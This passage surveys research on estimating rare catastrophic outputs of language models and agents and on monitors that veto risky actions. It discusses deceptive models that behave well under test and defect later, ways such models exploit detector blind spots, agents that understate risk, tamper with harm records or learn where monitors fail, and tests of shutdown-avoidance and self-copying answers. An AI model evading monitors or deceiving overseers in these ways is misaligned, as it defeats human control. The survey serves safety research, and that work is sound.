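The same harmful content can take countless forms, so adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers a tester has found gives only a lower bound on the total probability of harmful output. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that explores the most likely harmful continuations first and produces proven lower bounds, even when the probability of a harmful output is extremely small. Such a bound can refute a developer's claim that a model is safe enough. A risk account needs an upper bound, however, and a tester who has seen no harmful answer still has to use the rule of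 three to get one.

Testers who have the model's weights can also calculate *gradients*, which show how a small change in the input would raise or lower the score of a particular output. They can record the model's *activations*, the numbers each layer passes to the next, and study how often these come near the values that would produce a failure.

### The Alignment Research Center's argument

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the main argument for this work. It describes a powerful engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. A second program, the catastrophe detector, checks whether a suggested action would cause such harm. The developers can use the detector in training, but running it on every later suggestion would cost too much. They want to know the probability that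 a random input from some distribution leads the assistant to suggest an action that the detector flags.

Adversarial training fails when bad inputs are too rare to find. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, suggests treating the search for them as a random process. Even if the search has found nothing, the method has some probability of producing a bad input, which could be estimated from the model's structure. Suppose a detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once, and the model has an internal feature behind each of them. If each feature is active on one input in 100, and they are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, which is far too small to estimate by sampling.

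The center's most ambitious claim concerns deceptive models, which behave well when they suspect a test and plan to cause harm later. Even a skilled one will probably mistake a test for a real opportunity occasionally. A benign model has no such plan, and catastrophic actions are too complex to take by accident. Suppose the deceptive model makes this mistake on one test input in a trillion, while the benign model's risk is 10^-40. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of a billion in either direction would still tell them apart.

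The claim fails under several conditions, most of which the center describes itself:

- **The detector has a blind spot.** If it has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions, and the model knows which, a deceptive model can choose those and look benign.
- **False alarms are too common.** If the detector wrongly flags one harmless action in ten billion, both models trigger it at about that rate, and the deceiver's one in a trillion disappears among the false alarms.
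- **The testers can't produce the trigger.** A model could wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve. If the solution is one particular string of 256 bits, a random string matches it with a probability of about 10^-77, far below even the benign model's risk in the example.
- **The estimate misses a connection.** If a deceptive model activates all 20 features whenever it decides to cause harm, their joint probability is the probability of that decision. A method that treated them as independent would report 10^-40 for exactly the model it should catch.

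The center gives a simple example of a missed connection. One layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time does not keep track of how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50 percent chance of agreement.

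No efficient method is likely to work for every possible network, since estimating such probabilities accurately is at least as hard as problems widely believed to be intractable. The center hopes to avoid this obstacle by using the information that shaped the model during training. If training made a model deceptive, then a computationally feasible process had enough information to produce the deception, and an estimator that followed the same process might obtain that information too. Nobody has yet built such an estimator.

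### Wu and Hilton's experiments

Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies a version of the problem whose answers can be checked. It uses three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. Each model always chooses its highest-scoring next token, so all the randomness comes from the input. The task is to estimate how often the model chooses a particular target token.

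To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and picked target outputs with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could call the model only about 2^16 (65,536) times, so plain sampling would almost always have missed the target output.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare event common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model produces a target token when, and only when, the input contains a certain phrase, which one random input in a billion does. A tester generates inputs that contain the phrase 10 percent of the time, and weights each appearance of the token by the input's original probability divided by its new one, which is 10^-8 here. The expected average over all the inputs is 0.1 × 10^-8 = 10^-9, the token's true probability, and a few dozen inputs are enough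 to estimate it.

The hard part is choosing the new distribution. Wu and Hilton's simpler method works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of inputs and use gradients to calculate how much each possible token, at each position, raises the target's score on average.
2. Make the helpful tokens more likely.
3. Draw the next batch from the adjusted distribution, record the weighted count of target tokens and update the scores.
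4. After 256 batches, average the results.

This method treats every position separately, so it misses targets that depend on a combination of tokens, such as one that appears only when the last two words are the same. The other method, based on the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, starts from one input and changes a token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change so that it spends more time on inputs with a high target score, which lets it find these combinations.

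*Activation extrapolation* estimates the event's probability from ordinary inputs, without searching for one that causes it. The better of its two versions runs the model on 65,536 inputs and records the activations just before the output. It finds the direction in which the activations would have to move least to produce the target, and splits each activation into a part along that direction and a remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, which gives 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and calculates the share that would produce the target. The baseline version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses the curve's tail to estimate the probability.

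Wu and Hilton scored each estimate e of a true probability t with the loss t/e − ln(t/e) − 1. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation from recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
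| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis-Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size, and the version that handles combinations did best on the two larger models. But these losses make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer trying to estimate the probability of a failure would not have true probabilities to fit. Recombining activations also stopped improving when they gave it many more samples, because the parts it treats as independent are actually dependent.

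They remain interested in activation extrapolation for two reasons. First, importance sampling has to find examples of the event, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but anyone can estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random. Second, developers could train a model to lower its estimated risk. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, since the estimate comes from bad inputs that the search has found. An estimate based on activations would offer a new way to train against failures that no search can find.

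The center's follow-up, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), studies simpler networks, which are wide and have random weights. Its method uses no samples and estimated these networks' average outputs much more efficiently than sampling did. However, the networks are untrained, and a dangerous disposition would come from training.

### Better scoring and multilevel splitting

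Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both the scoring and the methods. The loss above is undefined when an estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that works. This was why Wu and Hilton needed the correction curve. Parulekar and Liu replace their loss with:

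> loss = t^(α − 2) × ∫ |x − t| / (x + ε)^α dx, with x running between the estimate e and the true probability t

The tiny constant ε keeps the loss finite when e is zero. The exponent α sets how much larger the loss is for an underestimate than for an overestimate. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's loss. With α = 1.5, the loss for a tenfold error is about 3.0 in either direction. An optional further factor gives more weight to the rarest events. At every setting, the loss is smallest when the estimate is exactly right, so there is no advantage in deliberately distorting an estimate.

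Their estimation method adapts *multilevel splitting*, which replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. A probability of one in a billion is about the same as 30 successive events that each have a 50 percent chance. The method takes these steps:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs, and draw a population of activations from it.
2. Score each one by how far the target token is from being the model's top choice.
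3. Set a threshold within the population's scores, discard the activations below it and record the share that survive.
4. Copy the survivors and move the copies around at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target becomes the top choice.
6. Multiply the recorded shares.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the new method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more (α = 2), recombined activations did better because that method tends to overestimate. An operator enforcing a limit on catastrophe would probably also prefer estimates that err on the high side. But a tendency to overestimate in this test doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is high enough to serve as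 a harm bound.

The errors were still large, and their spread across tokens ranged from a factor of about four to more than a thousand (0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten). The "true" values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of 10^-9 should appear only about four times in 2^32 inputs. Parulekar and Liu say the method may count activations that no real input can produce, and they describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

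### Forecasting the worst query

Large commercial models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a refusal a thousand times and a dangerous answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. Two queries that were both refused may have elicitation probabilities of 10^-3 and 10^-12, which would make the first a billion times more likely to produce the behaviour each time it is asked.

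The few worst queries often account for most of the risk. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

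Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and for simplicity uses only two of the ten points. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^-8, so Q(100) is about 10^-8. The highest is 10^-6, so Q(1,000) is about 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75 for ten times as many queries, and under the power law it keeps shrinking by that factor:

| Queries | Exponent | Forecast for the worst query |
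|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.375 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.53 | 1 in 340 |

The forecast depends heavily on a few observations. If the highest elicitation probability in the test had been 10^-5, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about one in 90, roughly 26 times higher.

To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions, which takes a single pass through the model. They compared their method with a baseline that fits a curve to all the elicitation probabilities instead of just the highest.

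| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme values | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Errors are measured in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50. Since 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, a minority of large errors must account for much of that. These forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

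A fixed sentence covers only one way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword specific to each substance. Their forecasts of whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 percent of cases.

They also tested whether different instructions from businesses could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its own weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points on questions where no instruction in the small test had pushed the probability above 50 percent. A model's multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what it does when it has real tools.

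The forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this was impractical for them. In the example, the original line implies that one query in 25 trillion succeeds more than half the time, so a service handling a trillion queries a year would probably receive none. If the highest observation had been 10^-5, about one query in a billion would succeed that often, and the service would receive roughly a thousand a year.

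### Estimating the risk of a harmful answer

Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences because sampling enough whole answers takes too much computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the computation needed. They first gave 313 harmful requests, without any special tricks, to five models trained to refuse them. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

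| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, top choice only | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to answers instead of inputs. They use *steering* to make an unsafe version of the model. They compute the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add it to the model's activations as it generates an answer. They keep the unsafe version close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. An automatic search picks the strength of the steering and the blend. They then weight each harmful answer from the unsafe version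 by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

If 250 of 500 steered answers are harmful and their average weight is 2 × 10^-4, the estimate is 250 × 2 × 10^-4 / 500, or 10^-4. Plain sampling would need about 10,000 answers to produce one harmful answer on average. Across the experiments, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The experiments also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up) in two of the models. The method helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

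The estimate is right on average over many runs, but a single run can give one that is far too low. If the original model sometimes causes harm in a way that the steered model almost never does, a few hundred samples will probably miss it. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 samples drawn directly from the original model, which can't confirm probabilities much below 10^-4. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12, and the experiments don't show whether those are accurate.

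When another model paraphrased each request 25 times, with none of the paraphrases meant to get round the safeguards, the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. The result for a single query is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat a topic. Risk estimates for 30 percent of the paraphrases predicted the worst cases among the other 70 percent, though this extrapolation is much shorter than those Jones and colleagues attempted.

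### From a rare output to a catastrophe

The methods estimate different events, and none of them is a catastrophe.

| Source | What varies at random | Event | Range checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | The input | The model's top choice is one particular token | Down to 10^-9 |
| Angell and colleagues | The answer to a fixed query | A judging model calls the answer harmful | Down to about 10^-4 |
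| Jones and colleagues | The query | The worst query in a large set has a high elicitation probability | Mostly up to 90,000 queries |
| A catastrophe limit | Users, inputs, answers, tools and the outside world | Irreversible harm after any number of steps | None |

An estimate also holds only for the distribution of inputs used to compute it. Wu and Hilton generate every token independently, which real users never do, and Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the test. Suppose a failure requires a strange phrase that appears in one random message in a billion. If someone posts the phrase online and it then appears in one message in a million, the risk per message rises a thousandfold even though the model hasn't changed.

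Because attackers choose their inputs, the relevant risk is the highest one they can find with the time and resources they have, which can be far above the average over ordinary users. An attacker who sent the Phi-4 request in its original wording would need about a million attempts to expect one harmful answer, but one who tried all 25 paraphrases five times each would have at least a 65 percent chance of getting one within 125 messages.

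The risk of catastrophe also depends on what happens in the world after a model gives a harmful answer. Suppose one message in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon, the model gives harmful help to one such request in 10,000, and one such answer in a million leads to a catastrophe. The risk per message is 10^-15, or 0.1 percent a year over a trillion messages, which is ten times a yearly limit of one in 10,000. Low-probability estimation can supply the rate of harmful help, but studying the model's outputs can't settle how often that help leads to a catastrophe. If one harmful answer in 10,000 does, instead of one in a million, the yearly risk is about 10 percent.

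For agents, the chain includes many of the model's own steps. Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to long conversations, which needs a simulated user and multiplies the weights from every turn. If the weight at each turn can vary by a factor of ten, the product over 20 turns can vary by a factor of 10^20, so a few samples may determine the estimate. An agent would also need a simulated environment that responds realistically to every tool call, including calls that real users have never made.

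Importance sampling and multilevel splitting make failures more common, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns may be dangerous during evaluation if the failures are severe. An agent steered into unsafe behavior with access to real systems could cause the harm the test was supposed to measure. The paper instead uses extreme value theory to forecast an agent's worst result on many new tasks from its results on a few. It also trains agents to make these forecasts more accurate by repeatedly splitting the training tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large one that stands in for real use. This could help with failures that range from small to large, such as trading losses. It offers less protection against a model that behaves perfectly until it sees a real opportunity, since its earlier results would give no sign of the coming failure.

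## Whose probability estimate governs

An agent asks to install an update on a power station's control system, and the operator allows this action a risk of at most 10^-6. The agent estimates the risk at 10^-9, the developers' analysis gives 10^-7, and a separate monitor gives 10^-4. Whether the agent may go ahead depends on how the operator combines the three estimates.

| Rule | Combined estimate | Verdict |
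|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10^-4 | Forbidden |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.3 × 10^-5 | Forbidden |
| Geometric mean | 2.2 × 10^-7 | Allowed |

The geometric mean averages the exponents, here −9, −7 and −4. It suits noisy readings of one quantity, when each reading is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The arithmetic mean suits rival theories when exactly one is right, as in the earlier correction for flawed arguments. If each theory has a one-in-three chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the three estimates, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the monitor is right. The average stays above the limit unless the operator gives the monitor less than about a 1 percent chance of being right.

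Estimates that differ by a factor of 100,000 probably rest on different assumptions, so the arithmetic mean is a better default here than the geometric mean. The geometric mean is also easy to manipulate. If the agent lowers its own estimate from 10^-9 to 10^-15, the geometric mean falls a hundredfold while the arithmetic mean barely changes. The maximum is a valid harm bound whenever at least one estimate is high enough, but it lets a single poorly supported estimate block any action.

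### Who could supply the estimate

The agent often knows the most about its own action. It has read the files and planned its next steps, and it may have found a problem that nobody else has seen. But if its training rewarded finished work, it has a reason to understate the risk, and if it has a dangerous disposition, its estimate is worthless. An operator can still use the agent's estimate when it is higher than everyone else's. A dishonest agent could then block its own work by overstating the risk, but it couldn't lower the estimate the operator uses.

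Designers can spend months on an analysis before any particular job puts pressure on them. But in advance they can only rate kinds of action, not individual ones. Deleting a file might carry a risk of 10^-9 in most cases and 10^-4 when the file is the only backup. A single figure for all deletions will be much too high for most or much too low for the dangerous ones. The designers' employer also earns more if the product can do more, which favours low estimates.

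A separate monitor sees the actual request, and its developers don't have to reward it for completing the task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a monitor called Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action leads to harm and reject the action if that probability is too high. When the stakes are high, a second copy could check the first, although both would probably miss the same harms. A monitor may also understand a situation less well than the agent does, and an agent that makes thousands of requests can learn where the monitor goes wrong.

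Outside evaluators and regulators have no product to sell and can compare several companies, but they can't judge a trillion messages a year, and they depend on the companies for access to models and records. A regulator may overestimate risk because the public blames it more readily for a disaster it allowed than for a cure it delayed. An evaluator whom the company pays and can replace has a reason to underestimate risk.

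Each of these parties is best suited to a different task. A regulator can set the limit and approve the estimation method, designers can rule out some actions in advance, and a monitor can estimate the probability of catastrophe for each remaining request. The agent may raise that estimate but not lower it. The monitor's method still needs a rule for cases where several theories fit the evidence but imply different levels of danger.

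### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the members vote with equal weights, they may outvote the correct member and approve a dangerous action. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be below the true probability.

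Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method weights each one by its *posterior*, its probability after updating on the data by Bayes' rule. Suppose three theories about the power station have these posteriors:

| Theory | Risk of the update | Posterior | Risk × posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^-7 | 0.9 | 9 × 10^-8 |
| B | 10^-9 | 0.0995 | 10^-10 |
| C | 10^-4 | 0.0005 | 5 × 10^-8 |

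The simpler of the two main results applies when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The monitor picks the theory with the largest product of risk and posterior probability, and uses that theory's risk as its harm bound. Here it picks A and allows the update. If C had a posterior of 0.001, its product would be 10^-7, and the monitor would pick C and forbid the update.

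With enough data, this bound is at least as high as the true risk. The true theory eventually has the largest posterior, so another theory can have a larger product of posterior and risk only if it gives a higher risk. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough. If C is true in the example, the monitor's bound is currently a thousand times too low.

The theories also have to make different predictions about ordinary events. If A and C differ only in the probability they assign to the catastrophe, a record without a catastrophe can only lower C's posterior, even if C is true.

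An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The posterior of the true theory may therefore never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. Let w be the prior probability of the true theory and β the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. (β is written as δ in the paper, but δ here means the total risk limit.) With probability at least 1 − β, the posterior of the true theory never falls below βw.

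The proof treats 1 divided by the true theory's posterior as the price of a stock. The price starts at 1/w and its expected value never rises, so an investor can't expect to profit by buying the stock. If the price had more than a β chance of ever reaching 1/β times its starting value, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that level. The chance is therefore at most β.

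The monitor therefore ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The *cautious hypothesis* is the kept theory that gives the action the highest probability of harm. If α is below βw, then with probability at least 1 − β the true theory stays in the set at every step and the harm bound is never too low. The bound covers every possible action at once, so it remains valid despite the selection that earlier made a correct average too low, provided the monitor knows everything the agent knows.

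In the example, let β be 1 percent. If the true theory had a prior of 10 percent, α could be 0.0009, so the monitor would drop C and allow the update. If its prior were 1 percent, α would have to be below 0.0001, so the monitor would keep C and forbid the update. The verdict thus depends on the true theory's prior, which nobody can know without knowing which theory is true. If the true theory isn't among the candidates, there is no guarantee.

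A catastrophe limit makes this requirement severe. The total risk is at most β plus the sum of the harm bounds in the account, so β can't exceed δ. If δ is one in 10,000, half of it goes to β, and the true theory has a prior of one in a million, then α has to be below 5 × 10^-11. The monitor would have to look for predictions of disaster even among theories with less than a billionth of the posterior.

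Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. One theory predicts harm itself, and another predicts only whether the system will record harm. Both fit the data equally well while the recording works, and with a small enough α, the monitor very probably keeps both until the recording first fails. If tampering is harm under the correct theory, the monitor can block the first attempt. A successful attempt would create false records that favour the wrong theory.

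### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features raise the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each pull adds random noise. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, and each one is a theory about the machine.

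If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about equal to the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards. A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a limit C. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

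| Source of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| The true theory, which a real monitor wouldn't know | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 10% |
| Average over all theories | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C, and usually less reward than with the true theory |
| Cautious hypothesis, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Cautious hypothesis, α near 1 | Frequent deaths, because it rarely rejects an arm |

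Between these extremes, the cautious hypothesis performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. Taking more risk increased the reward until, at C = 10 percent and a high α, so many episodes ended early that the reward began to fall. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as a small α, although the experiment violated the rule's assumptions.

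Even with a perfect probability estimate, a loose per-step limit allows a high cumulative risk. If every step carries a 10 percent risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 percent. To keep the risk over a 25-step episode within 10 percent, the per-step limit C would have to be about 0.4 percent.

The true theory starts with a probability of one in 1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above that value. In practice, the estimates were too high far more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50 percent, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. A monitor's overall rate of underestimation can therefore be low even if it often underestimates the risk of the most dangerous actions.

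### Keeping the predictor honest

A monitor could also have its own aims and understate the harm of actions that serve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this danger in a more detailed design for Scientist AI. Training rewards the predictor for matching the posterior given a fixed dataset, and never for what happens after someone uses its predictions.

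The paper's main theorem says that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones at any given level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. The researchers argue that both numbers are small because a predictor could cause the kinds of harm they consider only by understating risks in a coordinated way across many questions, which nothing in its training rewards. As an invented example, if the share were 10^-12 and training raised it at most a thousandfold, the bound would be one in a billion. The argument that the actual values are small is partly informal.

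The guardrail in this design withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of harm by more than a threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and when p is small, an increase of 0.69 doubles the risk. A threshold of 0.69 would block an answer that raised the risk from one to three in a billion but allow one that raised it from 10 to 15 percent. The operator would therefore also need a limit on the absolute risk.

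Small increases can also build up. If 100 answers each raise the odds of harm by 5 percent, the odds rise about 130-fold. The paper sets a separate threshold for the whole deployment, but assumes an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay within that threshold. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false for an agent halfway through upgrading an electricity grid.

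The theorem doesn't cover adversarial questions or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It measures safety against the posterior, so if the data give no sign of a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor will miss it.

### Planning for the worst case

The cautious hypothesis is used to veto actions that an agent has already chosen. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) instead builds caution into the choice. Its agent considers a set of models of the world and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. Suppose one action is worth 10 points under two models and −1,000 under a third, while another is worth 3 points under all of them. The agent chooses the second action. A single parameter sets how many models the agent considers, and with fewer models it might drop the third and choose the riskier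 action.

Given an assumption about an agent's set of models, designers can make the probability that it avoids causing "unprecedented events" as close to 1 as they want by making it sufficiently pessimistic. They don't have to list the events they fear. This is an advantage over a chance constraint, which controls only the events it names. But the guarantee doesn't cover harms that have happened before. A pessimistic agent is also reluctant to explore, so it may hand decisions to a mentor, such as a human. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

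Operations researchers apply worst-case reasoning to the limit itself. A *distributionally robust chance constraint* requires:

> P(catastrophe within the horizon | π) ≤ δ for every distribution P in a chosen set

The size of the set of possible distributions can matter more than the data. The aircraft's safety margins of 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations were calculated for Gaussian disturbances. If the planner knows only the mean and standard deviation, the set contains every distribution with those two values, and by Cantelli's inequality the worst-case probability of exceeding the mean by at least k standard deviations is 1/(1 + k²).

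| Permitted risk | Margin, Gaussian | Margin, worst distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 3.7 | 100 |
| One in a million | 4.8 | 1,000 |

An operator could also include every distribution in which the probability of any event differs from the best estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The worst-case risk is then at least 0.1 percent, so no action can meet a limit of one in a million. If the set instead includes every distribution in which the probability of any event is at most ten times the best estimate, an action meets the limit when its estimated risk is below one in ten million. The operator has to justify the choice of set, just as a user of the cautious hypothesis has to justify α and the priors.

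### A mentor's behaviour as the standard

An operator who can't estimate tiny probabilities might ask only that the agent be about as safe as a trusted person. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent either acts or asks a mentor for help at each step. Let μₜ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus its own. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 99.99 percent and the agent with 99.9 percent, the regret is 0.09 percentage points.

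The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. The goal is for both its regret and the share of steps when it asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

In general this is impossible. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of questions approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 100 percent. The agent would then be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor was perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with two actions, one of which is safe. Learning which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others.

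Suppose an agent takes a million steps, divided into 10,000 sections, and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, which makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000, the agent has about a one-in-77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings where mistakes are harmless. The other, *local generalization*, is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The algorithm learns to imitate the mentor by asking occasional questions, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever a situation is too different from those in which the mentor chose the action the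 algorithm is considering, which keeps each mistake small.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward. In one example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help. The paper proves that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe under these assumptions also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor, even when mistakes are irreversible.

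They describe the algorithm as not ready for practical use. It has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. A 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably need the same treatment, but two computer commands that differ by one character can have entirely different effects. An encoding that placed those commands close together would violate local generalization.

The guarantees also improve very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bounds on the share of steps at which the agent asks a question and on the extra risk both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 2)) after T steps. With n = 10 and constants left out, the agent could still be asking at 28 percent of steps after a trillion steps, and reducing the bound on extra risk to one in 10,000 would take about 10^88 steps. The algorithm may do much better than its worst case, and an initial set of examples could help,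 but the theorem alone can't justify a small δ.

A mentor doesn't remove the need for a probability limit either. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe with probability 5 percent, an agent with zero regret would too. Plaut and colleagues want high-stakes systems to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. For work that no human has done before, the operator has no record to judge the mentor's safety by.

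### The cost of too much caution

A theory might match the true one until next Tuesday and then predict that every file deletion will be catastrophic. Earlier data cannot refute such a theory, so only a low prior keeps it out of the cautious set. Bengio and colleagues list the overestimation of harm as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions.

Overestimates use up a risk budget too. If every harm bound is a thousand times too high, the budget covers only a thousandth of the actions it could safely cover.

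Taking the maximum separately for each action wastes more of the risk budget. Suppose there are 100 theories and 100 planned actions, and under each theory a different action has a risk of 10^-4 and the other 99 are safe. The cautious hypothesis gives every action a harm bound of 10^-4, so the bounds add up to 1 percent, but the plan's total risk under each theory is only 10^-4. A monitor that assessed the whole plan under one theory at a time would find this smaller bound and still be cautious, but it would need to know the agent's plan in advance.

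### Searching for underestimates

These guarantees assume exact posteriors, but a real monitor would use a neural network to approximate them. One remedy is a safety margin. If the monitor's error is at most 0.1 percentage points, it can subtract that amount from the limit before comparing its estimate with the limit. This works for a limit of 5 percent, but not for a limit of one in a million, which is a thousand times smaller than the error.

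Rare errors can also be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues (2026) expect their predictor to become accurate on nearly all the questions it receives in use, but acknowledge that it may remain overconfident on a few. If an agent looks for actions that pass the monitor, those few questions may come up often.

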